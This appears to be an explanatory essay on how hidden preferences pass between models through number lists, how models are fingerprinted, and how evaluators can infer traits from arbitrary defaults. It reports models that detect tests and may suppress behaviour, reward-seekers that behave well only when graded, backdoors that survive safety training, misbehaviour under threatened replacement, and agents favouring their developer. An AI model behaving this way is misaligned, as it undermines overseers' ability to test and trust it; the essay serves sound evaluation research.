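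The acquired liking is often fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that its method grew out of a prompt-based version that worked in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that the liking could also depend on the system prompt. Before training, their Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. A student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named it 50.4% of the time with that prompt, but 12.9% with an empty one. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's. Because the liking disappeared when one line of the prompt changed, it lacks the consistency across situations that a trait should have.

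The transfer also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which restricts how each weight matrix can change. It disappeared when they trained all the weights freely, so they call it a LoRA artifact. That label is too narrow, because Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also produced strong transfer with explicit regularization penalties in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They suggest that such restrictions favour simple changes to the model, which may carry the hidden liking along with the numbers. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether a similar restriction explains the original GPT results.

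### Information that nobody can read

A model's outputs carry information about a disposition if their probabilities would have been different without it. Nobody has to understand the outputs for this to be true. Suppose a neutral teacher writes 7 for 10% of its digits and an owl-loving teacher writes it for 10.5%. A reader would never notice. But if an observer knows both rates and the digits are independent, each digit from the owl-loving teacher adds an average of

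$$0.105\ln\frac{0.105}{0.1}+0.895\ln\frac{0.895}{0.9}\approx 0.00014\text{ nats}$$

of evidence that the teacher likes owls. After 10,000 digits, the evidence typically favours the owl-loving teacher by about 4 to 1. After 100,000, it does so by nearly 900,000 to 1.

Real demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the lists affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student. This is consistent with a weak signal that some sets of lists happen to carry better than others.

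Detecting a difference is also easier than knowing what it means. With enough number lists from a teacher model that prefers owls and from a neutral one, a statistician could show that the lists differed, but the digit counts wouldn't reveal that the difference had to do with owls. A student model trained on the first teacher's lists picks up the preference only because it shares that teacher's starting weights, and an investigator would still have to think of asking the student about animals to discover it.

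Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They drew lists of numbers uniformly at random and estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists, leaving selected numbers out of the loss, and the copy's favourite changed. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in seed or data order. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the link between a number and an animal can be an accident of one model's weights rather than part of a general code that someone could learn to read.

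In subliminal learning, the lists of numbers carry information about the teacher's liking for owls because that liking changes them slightly. Not every arbitrary default is informative in this way. If a model would answer 17 whether or not it liked owls, the answer doesn't show whether the model likes them, however reliably it gives that answer.

### Recognising a model by its writing

Researchers can also use small regularities to work out which model wrote a text, even if they don't know what other traits accompany those regularities. An answer that most models share, such as "oak", does little to distinguish them, but ordinary prose contains many more habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise these habits. They collected 11,000 replies from each of five assistants, now several generations old: ChatGPT, Claude,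 Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. A classifier trained on 10,000 replies from each identified the source of the remaining replies 97.1% of the time.

To find out which habits gave the models away, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained new classifiers on each version:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original replies | 97.1% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
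| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Guessing | 20% |

Word choice clearly helps identify a model, since a jumbled list of its words is nearly enough to do so. But the models must also differ in what they choose to write about, or translating their text would have made them harder to identify than it did. Even the first token of a reply was enough to identify the model with around 50% accuracy.

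Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Base models are also somewhat harder to distinguish than their tuned versions, with accuracy of 87.3% against 96.3% for four model families. Temperature is hard to infer from a reply. A classifier choosing among five temperatures for one model was right only 37.9% of the time.

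A more serious limitation is that the classifier always picks one of the models it was trained to recognize. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. An investigator who forgot to include the true source would get a definite but wrong answer.

Models can also acquire each other's habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, despite their shared base model. The classifier may therefore be detecting whose text a model learned from. These habits pass easily between model families because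 they are in the words themselves, whereas the preference for owls usually passes only to a student model that started out similar to its teacher.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Customers who pay a reseller for one model may unknowingly get another. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks for this with a two-sample test, which compares replies from the official service and the reseller to see whether they differ more than two samples from the same model would by chance. Unlike Sun and colleagues' classifier, the test doesn't need a list of candidate models.

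*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports applying the test to three resellers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different replies from the official ones on sets of mathematics and science questions. At the 5% threshold used, a completely faithful service would still fail about one test in twenty. A real difference also doesn't necessarily mean that the reseller has swapped the model, because lower-precision weights or different sampling settings can also change the replies. A pass means only that the test found no difference on those questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating the test as a certificate of faithful service.

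A firm default can provide a quick check on a model's identity, but it is better at ruling out a match than confirming one. If a supposed copy of gemma-3-4b-it answers 15 to Ansari's prompt with the same settings, it has given an answer that the real model gives at most three times in a thousand. An answer of 17 is much weaker evidence of a match, because Qwen3-8B nearly always gives it too.

### Why a name doesn't predict behaviour

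An investigator can identify a model from any reliable difference between it and other models, even one unrelated to the behaviour they want to predict. In Sun and colleagues' study, "certainly" was one of ChatGPT's most distinctive words. The word helps identify the model but doesn't indicate whether the model would falsify a test result. An investigator could predict that from the model's identity only if somebody had already watched the model in a similar situation. Likewise, a series of random digits could identify the person who produced it without revealing anything else about them.

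Knowing a model's preferences would be more useful than knowing its name, but even the preferences Slama and colleagues measured didn't reliably predict how well models performed tasks.

Matching replies guarantee similar behaviour on the same prompt. If the total variation distance between two services' replies is 0.02, no type of reply can differ in probability by more than 0.02. For example, if one service refuses a request 30% of the time, the other refuses it between 28% and 32% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover other prompts. The wolf-loving student named the wolf in fewer than 1% of replies with Qwen's system prompt, but nearly every time with the other system prompt. A tester who saw only the replies with Qwen's prompt would have no reason to expect that difference.

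Tests designed for simpler preferences can also miss behaviour that depends on the situation. Madl trained student models to match teacher models that tended to agree with users' false claims, leaving obvious words of agreement and correction out of the loss. The students acquired about 63% of the teachers' tendency, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

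## What an evaluator can infer from a systematic default

If direct audits can miss a trait, an evaluator (anyone who tests a model to predict how it will behave in use) might look for indirect signs of it. A default choice is one of the easiest signs to collect. Training never rewarded that choice, and its value as evidence depends partly on whether this makes it a more or less reliable sign of the trait.

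### Choices that the reward left alone

Evaluators usually test behaviour that matters, such as honesty, but developers train that behaviour heavily, which makes it hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) discusses "reward-seekers", models that try to do whatever they expect graders to reward. If developers train such a model against some misbehaviour, it may keep its underlying preferences and learn only that this setting is graded. Its good behaviour on the next test is then poor evidence of what it would do without a grader.

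A choice between equally rewarded options avoids this problem in principle. A job applicant may claim to love teamwork because the interviewer wants to hear it, but he gains nothing by choosing one of two identical chairs over the other. Likewise, a reward-seeker has no reason to answer "oak" rather than "maple", so something other than reward-seeking must produce the answer. The argument fails if the options only looked equal, as with ChatGPT's goblins, which came from a hidden reward.

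According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. Its example is a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user. Such a model might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If so, an evaluator who noticed only the habit would have a clue to the broader trait.

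These two arguments give opposite reasons for treating a model's habits as informative. In one, a default is informative because training did not shape it. Anthropic's example concerns a habit that is informative because training shaped it together with something larger, so the example does not support inferences from a default that training never shaped.

Behaviour that training didn't cover can still matter. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic now mostly blames gaps in safety training for Claude models' misbehaviour in tests where they acted as agents. At the time of Claude 4, that training consisted largely of chat data without tools, and in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on tendencies from pretraining. This gives evaluators a reason to test what training didn't cover, though the options in Anthropic's tests were far from equally good.

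A default that nobody selected for may reveal nothing about a model's dispositions. Hou and Tang could often predict their models' default puzzle solutions from a simple search rule: fill in the entity with the fewest possible values first, and try values in the order the prompt lists them. They tested the rule on new puzzles, using only versions where it gave a different solution from a search in name order. The rule matched 42–48% of replies in the three main models, while name order matched 11–16%. The default is systematic and partly predictable, but it reflects the layout of the puzzle and gives no sign that the model values one solution more than another.

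Other defaults do follow something like values. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they posed as friends who couldn't agree on weekend plans and asked the model to pick one of two activities "completely at random". Over 10,000 pairings, GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

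The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time in microseconds, which it could have used to choose at random. GPT-5.5 used the tool every time, but it often picked a rule for turning the number into a choice only after seeing the number. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation was 0.14.

Betley and colleagues could not rule out that the models were choosing what they thought best for the friends. The models' own preferences usually explained the choices better than separate ratings of each activity's benefit to the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to exclude that explanation.

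The activities met the request equally well but differed in cost, risk and how controversial they were. A value can affect a choice only if the options differ in something the value is about. A hunting trip and a hike differ in this way, but the numbers 17 and 18 hardly do. An evaluator interested in a model's values will therefore learn more from its arbitrary choices between meaningfully different options than from its choices between numbers.

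### How much a default changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a default should move an evaluator's opinion. If $T$ means that a model has some trait and $D$ that it has some default, then

$$P(T\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(D\mid T)\,P(T)+P(D\mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the trait, so the evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a given model has it. A common default appears in 90% of the models with the trait (90 models) and 80% of those without it (720 models). Finding that default raises the probability of the trait to 90/810, or about 11%. A rare default appears in 30% of the models with the trait (30 models) and 2% of those without it (18 models). Finding that one raises the probability to 30/48, or about 63%.

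| | Common default | Rare default |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the trait that have the default | 90% | 30% |
| Models without the trait that have it | 80% | 2% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.125 | 15 |
| Probability of the trait if the default is present | 11% | 63% |
| Probability of the trait if the default is absent | 5% | 7% |

The ratio in the third row determines how much a default changes the probability that a model has the trait. Among models with the trait, the common default is three times as frequent as the rare one, but it is nearly as frequent among models without the trait. High surprisal alone isn't evidence of the trait either, since an answer that appeared in 2% of both groups would leave the probability at 10%. The absence of the rare default is only weak evidence against the trait, because most models with the trait don't have that default.

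In practice nobody knows these percentages. Estimating them requires a set of models whose traits are already known from other evidence. A rate of 2% among 90 models without the trait is about two models, and an evaluator could see two even if the true rate were 6%. The probability of the trait would then be 36% instead of 63%.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) suggests that training a trait into a model and observing which harmless habits come with it is an unreliable way to get the percentages. Eliciting one trait did change others, but the effect of training trait A on trait B was often a poor guide to the effect of training B on A. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.18 with supervised fine-tuning, although it was 0.56 with GRPO. So the harmless habits that appear in a model trained to have a worrying trait may not be signs of that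 trait in other models.

Several defaults are better evidence than one only if each adds information. Two rare defaults with a likelihood ratio of 15 each would raise the probability to 96% if they were independent among models with the trait and among models without it. If one cause produced both, the second would add nothing. In Ansari's number data, for example, tuned models favoured 3 in 30 of 33 results for the range 1 to 5. Because 3 is odd and prime, they also appeared to favour odd numbers and primes, but this largely reflected their preference for 3. When the endpoints, multiples of 5 and each model's favourite number were removed, a preference for odd numbers was consistent across tuned models only for the range 1 to 100.

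### Tests in order

Suppose a coding agent can use either of two logging tools that do the same job, one from the developer of its model and the other from a rival. The agent nearly always uses the developer's tool, and an evaluator suspects that it favours the developer. The table lists tests that would rule out other explanations, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Test | Result that counts | Explanation it removes |
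|---|---|---|
| Swap the tools' positions | the choice stays with the company's tool | a habit of taking one place in the list |
| Rename the labels, such as A and B | no change | an attachment to a label |
| Reword the request | no change | a quirk of one phrasing |
| Read the probabilities | the lead is large | a near-tie that greedy decoding exaggerates |
| Ask the base model | it lacks the default | inheritance from pretraining text |
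| Ask other companies' models | they lack the default | a source that all the models share |
| Make the rival tool slightly better | the choice stays with the company's tool | breaking a tie |
| Predict a different behaviour in advance | the prediction succeeds | an isolated habit, or a pattern found by hindsight |

The order of the tests matters because a habit of choosing by position or label can distort the later results. If the agent always takes the first tool, improving the second one shows only how strong that habit is.

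Renaming should cover the tools' names as well as the letters beside them. Betley and colleagues tested the effect of names on coding agents that had to choose the best of four answers to a question. The same model had written all four, and the researchers shuffled the labels naming their supposed authors, so a fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general instructions but not on proofs. Since the answers were interchangeable, the labels must have caused the difference. The researchers also asked for capability ratings to check whether the agents thought one named model more capable, but the ratings didn't match the choices.

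An evaluator who rewords a question to test a default needs more than one alternative wording. In the 2023 survey *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues put each moral dilemma in six forms, combining three templates with two answer orders. They averaged the choices and also measured how much the choices varied across forms. Without the second measure, a strong lean that reverses with the wording would look like no lean. They add that the average depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each form.

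An evaluator can read the model's probabilities instead of drawing hundreds of samples, but has to read them at the right place. The Qwen3 models Ansari tested normally begin with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so the probability that a bare number comes first is practically zero. Ansari closed that block in advance, so the results may not apply to the models' usual mode. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats the logits as the quantity that economists normally estimate from people's choices. But a habit produces a gap between logits just as a ranking does, so the later tests are still necessary.

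Comparisons with other models can weaken the suspicion that an assistant favours its developer, but they don't settle it. If the base model already favours the developer's tool, later training may not have caused the preference, but the assistant could still favour its developer. If rival companies' models choose the same tool, its popularity is a better explanation than loyalty.

For the small improvement, the evaluator could first check that speed affects the agent's choices in other cases, then make the rival tool slightly faster and say so in its description.

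The last test is the most valuable, but it also gives false positives most easily. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes how this happens. Researchers place a model in a scenario where it faces replacement, see no misbehaviour, and keep changing the scenario until some appears. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. It might have declined anyway, because they had stopped at a version whose result was unusually high by chance. To reduce this risk, *Propensity Inference* tested changes on randomly sampled versions of a scenario instead of one promising version.

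Writing the prediction down first also helps. Before generating any answers to their new puzzles, Hou and Tang recorded which solution each search rule predicted. Slama and colleagues decided in advance that two qualifying models out of five would be weak general evidence that preferences affect task performance, three would be moderate, and four or more would be strong. Two models qualified, so they had to call the evidence weak.

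To test whether the agent's preference for its company's logging tool reflects a general bias, an evaluator could predict its choices outside software. Betley and colleagues gave models a user who was choosing between an interesting job at one company and a less interesting one at another, and who asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Many lists of papers would have satisfied the request, but a fixed habit of citing that paper couldn't explain why the rate changed with the company's name. If the logging agent showed the same pattern, the evaluator would have much better grounds for suspecting a general bias.

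### How many trials, and of what

A choice that splits 60 to 40 can easily look even in a small sample. The number of independent trials needed to tell a true rate $p_1$ from an even split is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-0.5}\right)^2$$

The constant 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, counting leans in either direction. The constant 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the test detects a real lean four times out of five. With $p_1=0.6$, the test needs about 194 trials. Detecting a 70–30 split takes 47 trials, while detecting a 55–45 split takes 782.

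Asking the same question 194 times gives an evaluator a good estimate of the model's default for that wording but no information about other wordings, so it can't establish how the model handles requests in general. Under greedy decoding, the 194 answers are normally identical and count as a single observation.

Using a few wordings many times helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a model chooses the company's tool half the time on average, but that this rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 (another invented figure). The variance between wordings is then 0.09, out of a total variance of 0.25 for a single choice, a share of 0.36. With $k$ wordings and $m$ repeats of each, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative is

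$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+0.36\,(m-1)}$$

Ten wordings repeated 20 times each make 200 trials, but they provide only about as much information as 26 independent trials. Even unlimited repeats of those ten wordings would provide no more than 28 independent trials would. The evaluator would learn far more by using 194 wordings once each.

Minor rewrites of one sentence may not count as separate wordings, since a model could respond to all of them in the same way. Hou and Tang allowed for this by grouping puzzles with a similar structure when they calculated margins of error. Similarly, ten model versions from one developer aren't ten independent tests of a claim about language models in general.

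### When a model recognises the test

Current models can often tell that they are being tested, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, measures how well models detect tests and how recognisable particular tests are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was in a test.

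This problem may affect trivial defaults less than answers to questions about honesty. A model that recognises a test of number choice has no obviously better answer than 17, because no single number looks biased. To appear unbiased, it would have to vary its answers across conversations without seeing the earlier ones. Some models may manage this by reasoning more. In the experiment on leisure activities, bias fell as models reasoned for longer, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none at their maximum setting. If recognising a test led a model to reason for longer, its bias could shrink during the test and return in ordinary use.

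The risk is greater for choices that look like tests of character. An agent that suspects it is being tested for loyalty to its developer has a clear reason to choose the rival's tool. Suppose half of the models that have both the trait and the rare default recognise the test and suppress the default. The default then appears in 15% of models with the trait instead of 30%, and finding it raises the probability of the trait to 45% instead of 63%.

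Evaluators can look for this effect by hiding the same choice in ordinary work. The coding agents in Betley and colleagues' experiment saw the models' names only as entries in a data file, which is less conspicuous than a direct question about which company they prefer. If a default appears in the file task but not in answers to the direct question, the model may have recognised the question as a test, although the two requests also differ in wording. Editing the model's internal activity may allow a cleaner comparison, because the prompt can stay the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which such an edit reduced test-aware behaviour and made replies more like those in normal use. An evaluator could apply a similar edit and see whether the default changes.

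Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have thought the prompts were research, and that they don't know what difference this would make. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, but evaluators still have to check whether a given model does.

### When training removes the default

Developers have good reasons to make arbitrary choices more even, and methods such as Lochab and colleagues' penalty on uneven choices among right answers can help. But an evaluator who used a default as evidence of a trait would lose that evidence. In the invented example, not finding the rare default lowered the probability of the trait from 10% to 7%. If training removes that default from every model, with or without the trait, not finding it leaves the probability at 10%.

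The coin-flip result shows that a model's choices can stop reflecting a preference it still has. The tool nearly removed the link between GPT-5.5's random choices and its preferences, but it gave the model no reason to rate the activities differently. Training might change the preference as well as the choices, because it changes the model's weights, while a tool affects only one conversation.

More direct evidence about training comes from bad behaviour that researchers planted in models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. Models with and without a hidden backdoor can behave identically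 in every test that lacks the trigger. Because the behaviour was planted, the experiment shows that training can fail to remove a disposition, but not that it usually does.

Training a model to choose evenly could also weaken the trait by accident. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports that much of the change in Qwen3.5-9B's other traits didn't depend on which trait the researchers were targeting, and that training tended to move the model back towards its base version. Researchers would therefore need to start with several copies of a model that has both the default and the trait, then train some to choose evenly and others, for just as long, on unrelated material. If both groups lost the trait equally, training in general would be responsible. If only the first group lost it, the default and the trait probably depended on something in common. If neither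 group lost it, evaluators would need to test the trait directly, or test the default on a checkpoint saved before the evenness training.
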